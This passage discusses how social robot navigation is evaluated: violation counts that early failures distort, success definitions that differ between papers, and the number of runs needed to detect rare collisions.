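A robot that fails early can also look more polite, because it has less time to break social rules. Among ten people, the robot broke activity-related distance rules 185 times with the layered method using GPT-5 and 170 times with GPT-5 alone. But GPT-5 alone failed more often and had shorter runs. Relative to average navigation time, the layered method had about 14% fewer violations.

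Even the definition of success varies between papers. In L2B, a run with a collision is a failure. In one SICNav test, the constant-velocity planner had a 100% success rate and a 5% collision rate, so success there can't have required avoiding collisions.

Averages also hide rare collisions. Ninety-nine passes with a gap of 0.5 m and one collision give an average gap of about 0.495 m, almost the same as a hundred safe passes. Counting collisions reveals them only if there are enough runs. If Bouton and colleagues' car collided on average once in 10,000 turns, it would still have a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 test runs without a collision. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a collision.
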